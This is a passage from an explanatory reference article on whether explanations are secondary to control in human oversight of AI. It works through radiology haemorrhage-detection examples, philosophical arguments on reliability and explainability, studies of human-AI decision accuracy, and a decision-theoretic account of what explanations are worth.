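# Explanations in human oversight of AI when control is the main aim

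## What does it mean for explanation to come second in the oversight of AI?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people deliberately monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the risks of its use. These people, called overseers, include a radiologist who checks the findings of a scan-reading program, an air traffic controller who can reject a computed flight path, and a person with diabetes who can switch off an automated insulin pump. Overseers have to notice when something is going wrong and be able to do something about it.

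Many AI systems make it hard for overseers to notice problems. Developers train these systems on data instead of writing out their rules, so engineers can inspect a system's operations, but often nobody can state its reasons for a given output. Explanations are meant to supply those reasons. Some people think overseers cannot do their job without them. Others think that a dependable system and a working off switch matter more, and that explanation is secondary. "Secondary" is ambiguous, however, and clarifying it requires some terms.

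### Oversight and control

The definition above follows *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a week-long research seminar in Germany in 2025. In this framework, oversight is always deliberate. An organisation has to choose the overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure, and their work succeeds if harms become rarer and milder. An overseer may also be the system's user, as the radiologist is. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), describes human oversight as the last layer of risk mitigation, one that depends heavily on the safeguards before it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors the EU institutions' use of personal data, says in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that a system needing frequent human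 intervention should not go into use until its makers have fixed it.

Control is the power to constrain, stop, override or change what an AI system does, before or while it acts. Gaube and colleagues treat control as part of oversight, since an overseer has to intervene as well as watch. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, separate the two. They borrow from the management literature a definition of control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", and they reserve the word for operational measures taken before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, such as a sandbox that limits what a program can reach. Oversight, for them, either comes after the fact, as with an appeal to a human reviewer, or belongs to management and policy. Its purpose is to detect failures, repair them or create incentives to avoid the next one.

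When a radiologist strikes out a false AI finding before signing the report, Gaube and colleagues would call both the checking and the correction real-time oversight. Manheim and Homewood would call the checking "active oversight" and the correction an act of control that it triggered. They admit that this distinction is not perfectly clean. In their example of a factory where human inspectors reject faulty goods, the label depends on whether a manager describes the inspectors as part of the production system or outside it. The distinction is still useful, because a hospital that only audits last month's reports has oversight in Manheim and Homewood's sense but cannot stop today's error. Below, "oversight" has the wider meaning that Gaube and colleagues give it, and "control" means the power to act.

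### Explanation and its neighbours

An explanation is information given to a person about why a system produced an output or behaves as it does. Explainability is the degree to which a system can be explained in this way. Interpretability is both the study of a model's internal workings and the understanding gained from it. A common form of explanation in medical imaging is the saliency map, a heat map laid over the scan to show which regions most influenced the program's output.

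Overseers also receive logs of what happened and when, alerts that a measurement is out of bounds, and confidence scores that express the system's certainty as a number. None of these explains why the system did what it did, but the literature often groups them with explanations. The EDPS checklist lists confidence scores under explainability, and so do Gaube and colleagues in one of their worked examples, although elsewhere they list explanations and uncertainty estimates as separate cues. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, count log files among the means of making a system understandable. They use "interpretability" more narrowly than the sense above, to mean presenting inputs and outputs in a form that people can grasp. Using "explanation" loosely does some harm here, because if everything an overseer reads is an explanation,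 nobody could sensibly claim that overseers can manage without one.

### The oversight loop in a radiology department

Gaube and colleagues separate the task from its oversight. In their example, the task is to find acute haemorrhage, fresh bleeding inside the skull, on a computed tomography (CT) scan of the head. An AI tool flags suspected bleeds, moves urgent cases up the reading list, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. A radiologist interprets the images and signs the report. A missed bleed can delay surgery, and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment. The tool does worse when the patient moved during the scan or has had an operation, and calcifications can cause errors.

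Oversight of this task is a loop of four steps: monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. Each intervention changes the situation, so the overseer goes back to monitoring.

While monitoring, the radiologist compares the tool's output with the scan, with earlier scans and with what is known about the patient. Gaube and colleagues treat this as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in. The relevant cues have to be available, and the overseer has to notice them and read them correctly. Explanations are one of six examples they give of how cues become available, alongside system logs, telemetry, uncertainty estimates, access to input and output data, and alerts. An explanation can be useful, as when a heat map centred on a calcified spot suggests that the tool has mistaken calcium for blood. But a radiologist may see the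 calcification without any help, and Gaube and colleagues list misleading saliency maps among the ways the oversight technology can itself fail.

Assessing the risk requires different information. The radiologist has to consider what would happen to the patient if the department acted on the output or ignored it, and how far to trust a judgement made at the end of a long shift. Knowing the patient's condition helps more with this than knowing how the tool works. A clinical safety officer who reviews many cases has more use for the reason behind an error, because it may show which patients the error will affect next.

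To decide, an overseer needs to know the options and the rules for choosing among them. In the CT example, fixed escalation rules cover critical findings, and the radiologist has discretion over everything else. When the radiologist and the tool disagree, an explanation might settle the decision, but so might a second opinion from a colleague.

The last step is intervention. The radiologist corrects the report, and if the errors form a pattern, the clinical lead can suspend the tool for the affected conditions and report the problem to the vendor. They need the authority, skill, willingness and time to act, and the action must be feasible. They can switch the tool off without knowing why it failed, but the vendor's engineers need to know why in order to repair it.

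The same loop runs in three layers, which differ in who watches and how fast they can act. Gaube and colleagues describe these layers for the CT tool roughly as follows.

| Layer | Overseers | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Reporting radiologists | Flags, confidence scores, saliency maps, the scan itself, disagreements between tool and radiologist | Override or ignore an output, seek a second opinion, escalate urgently |
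| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, processing times | Retrain or recalibrate the model, change the interface, restrict or suspend use |
| Compliance | Regulators, compliance officers, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, adverse-event notices, negligence claims | Order retraining, restrict or withdraw approval |

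In this example, saliency maps appear only in the top row and the other two layers use counts, complaints and records, but the framework doesn't require this. In the air traffic case that Gaube and colleagues also work through, the systemic layer keeps a log of intermediate steps, such as the wind estimates behind a predicted flight path, so that experts can use the model's explanatory output to trace why a prediction went wrong. For insulin pumps, too, they want the people in the systemic layer to see the algorithm's intermediate states. Explanations that arrive too late to help the person at the controls may still help the team that repairs the system.

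### Four conditions of effective oversight

The loop describes what overseers do. Sterz and colleagues ask what makes them effective. They propose that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold, and both the seminar and the EDPS build on this proposal.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A person overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button. For a person overseeing a program that ranks university applicants, the right to disregard the ranking and report the problem may be enough. Sterz and colleagues rule out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that everybody ignores by default.

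*Epistemic access* means that the overseer understands what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would do. Their knowledge can be incomplete as long as they know enough to reduce the risk.

*Self-control* means that the overseer can choose a course of action and carry it through. Lack of sleep or boredom can destroy it. If watching a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the oversight fails even if the overseer is sober, trained and well equipped.

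*Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests at stake. A racist who oversees a university admissions program could have ample knowledge and power and use them to disadvantage applicants of colour.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so effectiveness consists of moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this view, a person who had no real power to prevent a harm was not responsible for preventing it, whatever their job title. Effectiveness also comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave that threshold open, which makes the account flexible but also makes it hard to say whether a particular hospital's radiologists know enough.

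Explanation mainly supports epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder an overseer, and link each to the conditions it usually affects. They place explainable AI under the understandability of the system, which they link only to epistemic access. Stop buttons and similar options affect only causal power, while training can support all four conditions.

Explanation is therefore not sufficient for effective oversight, as past failures show. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax data against welfare claims and sent out debt notices between 2016 and 2019. In theory, staff had the power and the understanding to override the system, but management wanted volume, and many notices went out without proper review. A clearer account of how the program calculated a debt would not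 have changed the targets. In Poland, the EDPS reports, job centre advisers could formally override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it. The algorithm's outputs were also hard to assess. Better explanations might have helped advisers assess them, but would not have removed the pressure from managers.

Explanation is also not the only route to epistemic access. Eleven of the sixteen factors in the same list promote such access. One is domain expertise, since an experienced physician will spot a wrong diagnosis that a novice accepts. Others are training with known system errors, a tool that picks out the cases most in need of review, and a habit of forming one's own view before seeing the machine's output. Explainability is likewise only one of fifteen headings in the EDPS checklist, which also covers the authority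 to halt the system, a cap on workload, and fake anomalies planted to keep operators alert.

The conditions are not fully independent. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, as one would expect, but they also felt less knowledgeable. These results concern feelings about responsibility and do not directly measure how well anyone oversees. They do suggest that an overseer who cannot act may also feel uninformed, and that more explanation may be the wrong way to address that feeling.

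### Three meanings of "secondary"

With these terms in hand, the claim that explanation comes second splits into three claims. The distinction is this reference's own.

One claim is that explanation has value only as a means to control. On this reading a saliency map on a head CT is worth exactly what it adds to the radiologist's ability to catch and correct the tool's mistakes. If radiologists catch just as many without it, the hospital loses nothing by removing it, and if the map lulls them into accepting false findings, the hospital should remove it. This is a claim about the source of explanation's value and leaves the amount open. A mere means can be indispensable, as a speedometer is to a driver who has to keep to a limit. (Manheim and Homewood use the speedometer as their example of a device that makes oversight possible, and they name explainability and interpretability as critical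 enablers in the case of AI.)

Another claim is that control should take priority over explanation when the two conflict. For example, if the CT tool starts to miss bleeds in patients who have recently had brain surgery, the clinical lead can suspend it for those patients today or keep it running for another month so that engineers can collect more failures and work out the cause. Similarly, a department with money for one software improvement might have to choose between a better heat map and a quick way to withdraw a false alert that has already gone to the stroke team. Someone who ranks control higher would suspend the tool and buy the withdrawal function, but may still think that explanations matter for their own sake, for example because patients are owed them. The ranking matters only when the two conflict, and a good explanation that requires no extra time or money does not reduce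 control.

The boldest claim is that other safeguards can replace explanation altogether, and American device regulation comes close to a working example. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines a class of triage software that notifies clinicians of scans that may be urgent but does not mark or highlight any location in the original image. The FDA (2020), the US regulator of medical devices, placed a haemorrhage tool called CuraRad-ICH in this class. The manufacturer has to test the software on important groups of patients and state on the label where it may fail. No scan leaves the reading queue, and ordinary care remains the default for every patient, so a radiologist will still read the scan if the software misses a bleed, though perhaps later if other patients have moved ahead. Software in a neighbouring class in the same regulations, which helps with the diagnosis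 itself, tells the user where a finding is and what characterises it, but not why the software reached its conclusion.

The replacement can also be a second machine. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built a monitor for a commercial haemorrhage detector whose internals they could not see. Five separately trained models read the same scan, and the share that agree with the detector is used to measure confidence in its result. If the detector reports a bleed and no more than two of the five agree, the radiologist should trust the detector less and read the scan conventionally. The detector was wrong on 592 of 2,919 scans. At least one of the five models disagreed with it on 454 of these. On the other 138, all five made the same mistake, mostly because the bleed was extremely faint or something else in the scan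 closely resembled one. At least one model also disagreed on 848 scans that the detector had read correctly, so disagreement is a reason to look again but does not prove an error. The monitor shows the radiologist when to be suspicious but not why. It also needs its own training scans, and the benefit of adding more began to level off only after about 10,000.

A hospital could accept one of these claims and reject another. It could value saliency maps only as a means to control and still keep them because nothing else it has tried works as well. It could put control first in every conflict and still explain findings to patients who ask. Or it could run an unexplained triage tool behind strong safeguards and regret the lack of explanations, having found no good ones to buy. Each claim also needs its own kind of support. Showing that explanation is only a means requires showing that nobody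 is owed an explanation for reasons unrelated to control. The ranking matters only to the extent that control and explanation conflict. Whether explanation can be replaced depends on how well the substitutes perform, including on scans where the detector and all five of its monitors are wrong together.

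## Is a reliable AI system acceptable without explanations?

Reliability is the obvious candidate to replace explanation. Suppose a tool for detecting haemorrhages finds more bleeds than radiologists do and raises fewer false alarms. A hospital that refuses to use it because nobody can explain its outputs will miss some bleeds that the tool would have found. London, Durán and Jongsma, and Krishnan each published a version of this argument between 2019 and 2021, reaching much the same conclusion from different premises.

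### The case for putting reliability first

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the ethicist Alex John London argues that hospitals should choose AI systems the way doctors should choose treatments, by their proven effects. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Other treatments had a convincing theory behind them and harmed patients anyway. Doctors also have a duty to prevent harm, and choosing an explainable but less accurate system means more missed diagnoses and more needless tests. London therefore rejects putting explainability ahead of accuracy, at least in fields where people know little about the underlying causes.

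Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, objects to the comparison between AI and drugs. A doctor cannot explain how lithium works but can justify prescribing it to a particular patient on the grounds that it has helped people with similar symptoms and that trials support its use. A diagnostic AI tool takes the doctor's role rather than the drug's, and people expect reasons for a diagnosis. The objection is fair, but the doctor's reason for prescribing lithium is itself a track record, and a radiologist could give the same kind of reason for following a tool that has been right on most similar scans. However, an overseer is there to find the cases the tool gets wrong, and a track record doesn't show whether the current scan is one of them.

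London's argument also depends on a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) cites four studies that found no clear trade-off. Where an explainable system is as accurate as an opaque one, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the opaque one.

In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) take their main premise from reliabilism, the view in the theory of knowledge that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can give reasons for it. Under their version, computational reliabilism, a doctor may trust a computed chemotherapy dose because the system gives trustworthy results most of the time.

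Buijsman reports a view on which a reliable AI system needs more than a good test score. People have to specify, code, use and maintain it with the help of "reliability indicators", which include formal methods, performance measures, expert competence and the research culture behind the system. His example is a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if it did well on a technical test, it would not count as reliable, because experts know that face shape is not a reliable sign of criminality.

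This requirement makes the position more plausible but also harder to apply. Experts can dismiss the face program because they know what it takes as input. A CT scan shows the bleed along with other things, such as calcifications and traces of earlier operations, and experts cannot tell from the scan alone which of these a tool relies on. They can find out by testing the tool on scans that show the bleed without the features that usually accompany it, or those features without the bleed. Otherwise they need some insight into the model, which computational reliabilism was supposed to make unnecessary.

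Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation tools cannot do what they are meant to do. If a tool produces a heat map showing which parts of the input influenced an opaque system's output, we need a reason to believe that the map represents the system correctly. Using another tool to check the map raises the same problem, and so on without end. In a 2023 chapter, Buijsman replies that most explanation tools are not opaque themselves, so what matters is whether their output is faithful to the system. Some tools are more faithful than others. A simple model that approximates a complex one may misrepresent it. A counterfactual explanation names a smallest change to the input that would have changed the output, and anyone with access to the system can test this by making the change. The regress therefore stops for some tools, although these tools reveal only part of what the system does.

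In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) considers three purposes that people want interpretability to serve and argues that they can be achieved in other ways.

One purpose of explanations is to justify the user's beliefs. Krishnan, like Durán and Jongsma, argues that reliability is enough for this. Another purpose is to prevent discrimination. Krishnan argues that statistics on outcomes can reveal a bias and that developers have techniques for correcting it without an interpretable model. This is convincing for groups that an auditor has data on, but it does not help with a disadvantage that nobody thought to measure. The third purpose is to reconcile a human judgement with a conflicting output. Krishnan suggests that it is enough to know which features the system considered. This is her weakest answer, since Buijsman points out that showing people the importance of each feature improved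 their decisions little or not at all in experiments. For a CT scan, the "features considered" may also be the entire image.

### The accuracy of the human and the AI together

Buijsman (2026) reads these writers as sharing an unstated standard, that a way of making decisions is justified if it gives the right result often enough. He compares this with John Rawls's notion of imperfect procedural justice, on which a form of trial is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. Buijsman accepts the standard for the sake of argument but objects to what the others measure. In high-risk uses, an AI output rarely takes effect until a person has seen it and made a decision, so the accuracy that matters is that of the person and the system together.

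For yes-or-no decisions the arithmetic is simple:

*final accuracy = AI accuracy − share of cases where the person overrides a right output + share of cases where the person corrects a wrong one*

An overseer improves on the system only if they correct more errors than they introduce. Buijsman's evidence is meant to show that people rarely do this.

One of Buijsman's main examples is an experiment on fake hotel reviews. For *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) recruited 200 people online to classify 16 reviews each as genuine or deceptive, and paid them 12 cents per correct answer. Participants first judged each review alone, then saw the AI's verdict and could change their answer. In the group that saw only the verdict, accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it. Buijsman emphasises that the AI was 86% accurate, yet participants kept their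 own answer in 72% of disagreements.

The original study does not show people wasting advice from an AI that was much more accurate than they were. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but Schemmer and colleagues deliberately chose reviews so that it was right on only half of those participants saw. Anyone who always followed it would have scored 50%. They also did not tell participants how accurate the AI was.

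In the experiment, participants followed good and bad advice from the AI at almost the same rate. They switched to its answer 29.6% of the time when they were wrong at first and it was right, and 28.1% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. People who follow advice this way gain from it only if the adviser is right more often than they are, and the AI was not.

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 applicants each for a software job, based on mathematical ability alone. The applications used data from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how well each person had done in mathematics. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI, with an AI that was right about 75% or 85% of the time, or with a benchmark that was always right, and he told them how accurate their AI was. The first 12 applications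 were practice. The results below come from the other 32 and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. Results for the groups with AI are Dell'Acqua's estimated effects added to the average of the group without AI.

| AI support | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| Less accurate AI | about 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
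| More accurate AI | about 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Perfect benchmark | 100% | 84.8% | 19 |

In Dell'Acqua's study, ten more points of AI accuracy led to no detectable improvement in recruiters' decisions. This is a safer conclusion than the study's headline result, that recruiters did worse with the better AI. The gap in right-or-wrong accuracy is one percentage point and could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). It is borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05) only on a ten-point scale that also takes the recruiters' confidence into account. The safer conclusion is enough for Buijsman's purpose. By the arithmetic above, recruiters with the 85% AI turned right recommendations into wrong decisions more often than they corrected wrong ones, by about three applications in 32.

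Dell'Acqua blames inattention, and the times in the table fit this. But Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that recruiters would have scored 85% by accepting every recommendation the AI made. The recruiters with the perfect benchmark lost accuracy because they trusted the AI too little. They had read that it was right more than 99% of the time, but still rejected about 15% of its recommendations. Collins also doubts that the difference between the two imperfect AIs would replicate, because the experimental treatment was weak and the p-value on the confidence-weighted scale was barely below 0.05. The cause of the difference is also unclear, since the recruiters' instructions varied in wording as well as in numbers (one AI had performed "very well", the other "well").

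Collins's own remedy is to remove the recruiters. Judged by outcomes, this is hard to argue against for a simple prediction task with a known, stable error rate. It is less attractive where reliability varies. The haemorrhage tool described earlier does worse when patients have moved or had surgery, which its average accuracy over all scans doesn't show. Buijsman cites an experiment by Spatola (2024) in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that became less accurate as they worked. Participants who had seen only its answers kept relying on it as much as before.

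The other studies that Buijsman collects have mixed results. Yin and colleagues (2019) told some participants that a model was 95% accurate and others that it was 60% accurate. The first group agreed with the model 81% of the time and the second 75%, a small difference given the gap in stated accuracy. In a 2023 study of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, those who used GPT-4 for a business problem that required context it lacked gave answers 23% worse than unaided colleagues did. They seem to have trusted the AI too much, unlike Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who trusted it too little.

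Outcomes also depend on whether people can repair a system after it fails. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the moon's shape and colour made the cause easy to guess. Buijsman expects many errors to be subtler, and thinks engineers could fix those more precisely if they knew the causes. He admits that this may be partly wishful thinking, because engineers have few ways to change a trained model other than retraining it.

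### Would explanations solve the problem?

These studies show that people often make poor use of accurate advice, but not that explanations would solve the problem. Dell'Acqua did not test explanations, and his results could equally mean that recruiters need more training or, in line with Collins, that they should not be making the decision.

Schemmer and colleagues tested explanations by showing a second group the AI's verdict with the most influential words highlighted. This group's accuracy rose from 53.9% to 56.3% after the advice. Its members switched to correct advice more often than the other group (38.9% against 29.6%), but they were no better at resisting wrong advice. They held out against it 69.5% of the time, compared with 71.9% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. Highlighting therefore did not help with the task that matters most in oversight, catching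 wrong advice.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes a similar limit. Explanations raised appropriate reliance (accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones) by two to four percentage points, but did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong. Simpler information may help more. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an earlier hotel-review experiment and found that people did better when they knew the AI's accuracy than when they saw heat maps.

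Buijsman concedes that the evidence for explanations is limited. He notes that in many of the disappointing studies, people who saw explanations became no better at predicting what the system would do. He infers that the methods failed to explain the system, so the studies are weak evidence about what real understanding would achieve. This inference is reasonable, but if an explanation counts only when it produces understanding, Buijsman is defending something he says developers cannot yet supply for these systems. A hospital choosing a tool this year is limited to the explanations now available.

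He also argues that because explaining a decision takes effort, people probably would not do it when the stakes are high unless it led to better decisions. That may be true, but people also explain themselves to persuade, and a persuasive explanation of a wrong output makes the overseer's job harder.

Buijsman also accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better results, despite everything that can go wrong between the system and its user, there is no outcome-based argument against using it. This puts him closer to London than his title suggests. Both would judge a haemorrhage tool by what happens to patients, though Buijsman adds that the trial has to include the radiologist. He thinks there are other arguments against opaque systems, based on the autonomy of the people affected and the legitimacy of decisions about them, and he would rather keep such systems at some distance from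 the final decision.

### Does control require an explanation?

People want oversight to keep humans in control of important decisions as well as to make those decisions accurate. Some philosophers think this control is impossible without explanations.

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on the system that makes it. Buijsman illustrates this with human behaviour: nobody has to justify a craving for Chinese food, but a person who hits someone owes an explanation because the act affects somebody else. Robbins's own example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Nobody objected to its inexplicable moves because they could do no harm. Requiring all AI to be explainable would rule out many harmless uses without any benefit.

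Robbins argues that, for high-stakes decisions, an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable. That person, he says, could write those considerations into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. Buijsman replies, persuasively, that people can often judge reasons they could not have written down as rules. Passengers can tell whether a driver is good without being able to describe fully how to drive, and a radiologist can see that a highlighted spot is calcium without being able to program a bleed detector.

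So the catch fails, but Robbins's point about decisions still holds, and it changes what an overseer should ask for. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that fairness, trust and the chance to contest a decision depend on understanding why the decision is correct, and that seeing how the algorithm works serves these goals less well. For example, a close-up of a visible bleed would justify a diagnosis however the tool reached it, but it would be little help to an engineer who has to find out why the tool missed the next bleed.

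Brand, in *Clarifying the moral foundation of explainable AI* (2022), defends a stronger link between explanation and control. The argument has three steps. Explanations allow people to justify what they do in morally important situations. Being able to justify an action helps make a person responsible for it. And responsibility is what gives a person meaningful human control, a phrase that comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Brand concludes that explainable AI is "a necessary input to meaningful human control". (In later work Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, propose a broader framework based on moral duties.)

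Brand treats explanation here as an indispensable means. The argument has a gap because it moves from the premise that explanations *help* with justification and responsibility to the conclusion that they are *necessary*. Brand would have to show that nothing else can justify a decision, which London, Durán and Jongsma, and Krishnan deny. For example, a doctor who followed a well-tested dosing system can cite the tests as justification.

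Other accounts of meaningful human control have weaker requirements. *Meaningful human control* (2021) presents two conditions from Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven. The system must respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation (tracking), and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person with a proper moral and technical understanding of it (tracing). That person may be a designer, so tracing does not require every overseer to receive an explanation of every output. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* mentions a proposal for meeting both conditions without explainability, but argues that whoever makes the final decision is responsible for it only if they have access to an explanation of the system's recommendation.

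Brand's view is most appealing when the person and the system disagree, which is the paper's test case. If the tool reports a bleed and the radiologist sees none, the tool's good track record is a reason to defer but not a way to find out which reading is correct. An explanation might provide a way, but so might a second scan or a colleague. If so, the radiologist needs more evidence about the patient, whether or not it explains the tool.

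### The view from the battlefield

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, thinks that explanations are of limited use to military operators, who have to act on AI outputs under extreme time pressure. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile, for example, homes in on radar signals. The soldiers who launch it need to know when it will and won't work, and they can learn this without knowing why.

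Wood argues that if an opaque weapon operates with no human oversight, nobody reads its explanations during the mission, so they have no value at that stage. Reviewing them beforehand would not help either, because a list of everything that might influence the weapon's choices would be either unmanageably long or incomplete. If a person can approve or veto an attack, an explanation could help in principle, but a short one may omit the factor that matters and a long one takes too much time to read. Explanations can also mislead. Wood borrows an example from Rudin (2019), in which an image classifier's heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same, although the picture showed a dog.

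Wood also worries that commanders may treat explainability as a box to tick and assume that anyone with general training can operate any explainable system. They would then invest less in building a close working relationship between one person and one system, which Wood considers far more important. Engineers can still use explanations to train a weapon before deployment and to find out what went wrong after a mistake.

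Wood models the working relationship on that between a combat dog and its handler. A dog's mind is opaque, but a good handler can predict the dog's behavior better than an animal psychologist who knows more about dogs in general. Wood says he can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, including sniffing because there might be food and sniffing because there certainly is. When Buddy is certain, Wood has to leash him at once, because some human food is poisonous to dogs.

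The example partly works against Wood's argument. He knows what to do because he knows *why* Buddy is sniffing, an explanation he worked out for himself through long acquaintance. The analogy therefore shows that an overseer may not need explanations from the system, but not that an overseer can manage without understanding. Unlike a dog, a system can also change its behaviour overnight after a software update, and the handler would then have to get to know it again. Wood offers no experiments, so it is unclear how much familiarity with an opaque weapon would help an overseer.

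### A panel of experts

Most specialists who have considered the matter publicly seem to want both oversight and explanation. In 2025 MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG asked 30 experts from universities, companies and other organisations whether they agreed that "Effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability in AI systems." MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability* reports that 77% disagreed or strongly disagreed, mainly because they thought the two have different functions and support each other. Several warned that without explanations overseers would rubber-stamp the machine's decisions. Others said that explanations also serve fairness and due process, which oversight alone cannot secure.

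The reservations were about feasibility. David Hardoon of Standard Chartered Bank said that the need for explanations depends on what one has to explain, to whom and why. Teemu Roos of the University of Helsinki thought that modern systems have become too complex for some kinds of explanation, and Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management called AI explainability "a fallacy". Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore mentioned that explainability can add complexity and reduce performance, but he also described oversight and explainability as reinforcing each other.

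The vote is weak evidence on these questions. A magazine and a consultancy selected the panellists, and the statement they voted on is ambiguous. Anyone who believes that oversight cannot be effective without explanations will reject it almost by definition. The panel also did not vote on whether reliability reduces the need for explainability, so a panellist could disagree with the statement and still agree with London about which tool a hospital should buy. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute came close to combining the two views. She said that oversight does not remove the need for explainability, but that when explanation is impossible, strong oversight and expertise in the field become critical.

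## How much can an explanation improve an overseer's decisions?

The outcome test that London and Buijsman apply to AI tools also works for explanations. A heat map helps oversight if radiologists catch more of a haemorrhage tool's mistakes with it than without it. Decision theory provides a way to quantify this difference and to calculate limits on it before running an experiment.

### Explanations as information

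A decision-theoretic framework published in 2025 and revised in 2026 treats an explanation as a *signal*, meaning something a person observes before acting. For a radiologist using an AI tool, the signals are the scan, the tool's prediction and the explanation. The *state* is the unknown fact that matters, such as whether the scan shows a bleed. The *actions* are the options, such as accepting or overriding the AI's finding. A *utility* function scores each action in each state.

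The benchmark is an ideal reasoner who knows how often each combination of signals goes with each state. This reasoner works out how probable each state is, given the signals, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Let R(V) be the average utility the reasoner achieves with signals V, and R(∅) the average achieved from base rates alone. The value of the information in V is then

*R(V) − R(∅)*

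*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of information in the same way and illustrates it with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. Going without one in the rain means a loss of 100, carrying one on a dry day means a loss of 50, and the other outcomes involve no loss. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. Without a forecast, the best policy is to leave the umbrella at home, for an average loss of 30 a day. A perfect forecast would reduce that loss to zero, so it is worth 30 a day, and no forecast can be worth more.

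### Why an ideal reasoner learns nothing from an explanation

Proposition 1 of the framework concerns explanations that a program computes from the input and the prediction, as most heat maps are. For an ideal reasoner who already has the input and the prediction, such an explanation adds nothing:

*R(input, prediction, explanation) = R(input, prediction)*

The proof uses a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953. If someone can produce one signal from another without knowing the state, the new signal cannot be worth more than the original in any decision. Anyone who has the scan and the prediction could compute the heat map, so adding it cannot raise the ideal reasoner's score. The reasoner can always ignore the heat map, so adding it cannot lower the score either.

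The result sounds odd because the ideal reasoner, unlike a radiologist, knows how likely a bleed is for every possible scan and prediction, including scans on which the tool tends to mistake calcium for blood. A heat map centred on a calcification is useful to a radiologist who had overlooked the spot or did not know that the tool makes this mistake. Explanations of this kind can help only because people have limited attention, skill or access to the input.

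The framework describes several kinds of limited reasoner. Some see a blurred version of the evidence, and an explanation may help them get the relevant part with less effort. Others have the right beliefs but choose badly, and an explanation may help them judge when to follow the AI. Someone who knows nothing about either the task or the AI cannot assess an explanation, so to help them it would have to state the answer or the chance that the AI is right.

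*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) contains a similar theorem. Once people have seen a model's prediction, an explanation derived from the model alone cannot improve their understanding of the right answer or the model's errors unless they have their own knowledge of the task. For instance, someone who knows where the prostate is in an image can tell from an explanation that a model diagnosing prostate cancer has relied on the wrong region. In both results, an explanation's value depends partly on the overseer's expertise.

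Proposition 1 does not apply if the explanation brings in new evidence, such as an earlier scan that neither the tool nor the radiologist had used. It also does not apply to an auditor who has to find out what kind of model they have. Two models can give the same output for the same input and still differ inside, so their internals may contain evidence that their inputs and outputs don't.

### Three values of an explanation

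The framework separates what an explanation could achieve from what it does achieve, using three quantities.

The *theoretical value*, R(input) − R(∅), is how much the ideal reasoner gains from all the information in the case. No one could gain more than this with an explanation's help. Part of the gain comes from what the explanation itself conveys, and the rest comes from information in the input that the explanation can only help people find.

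The *human-complementary value* is the part of this gain that people have not already achieved. To estimate it, researchers collect people's decisions without the explanation and calculate how well an ideal reasoner would do who saw only those decisions. They assume that whatever information people use will show up in what they decide. The value is R(input) − R(human decisions), and it is small if people already read the case well. (If people know things that the AI's input lacks, their decisions have to be added to the input when setting the ceiling.)

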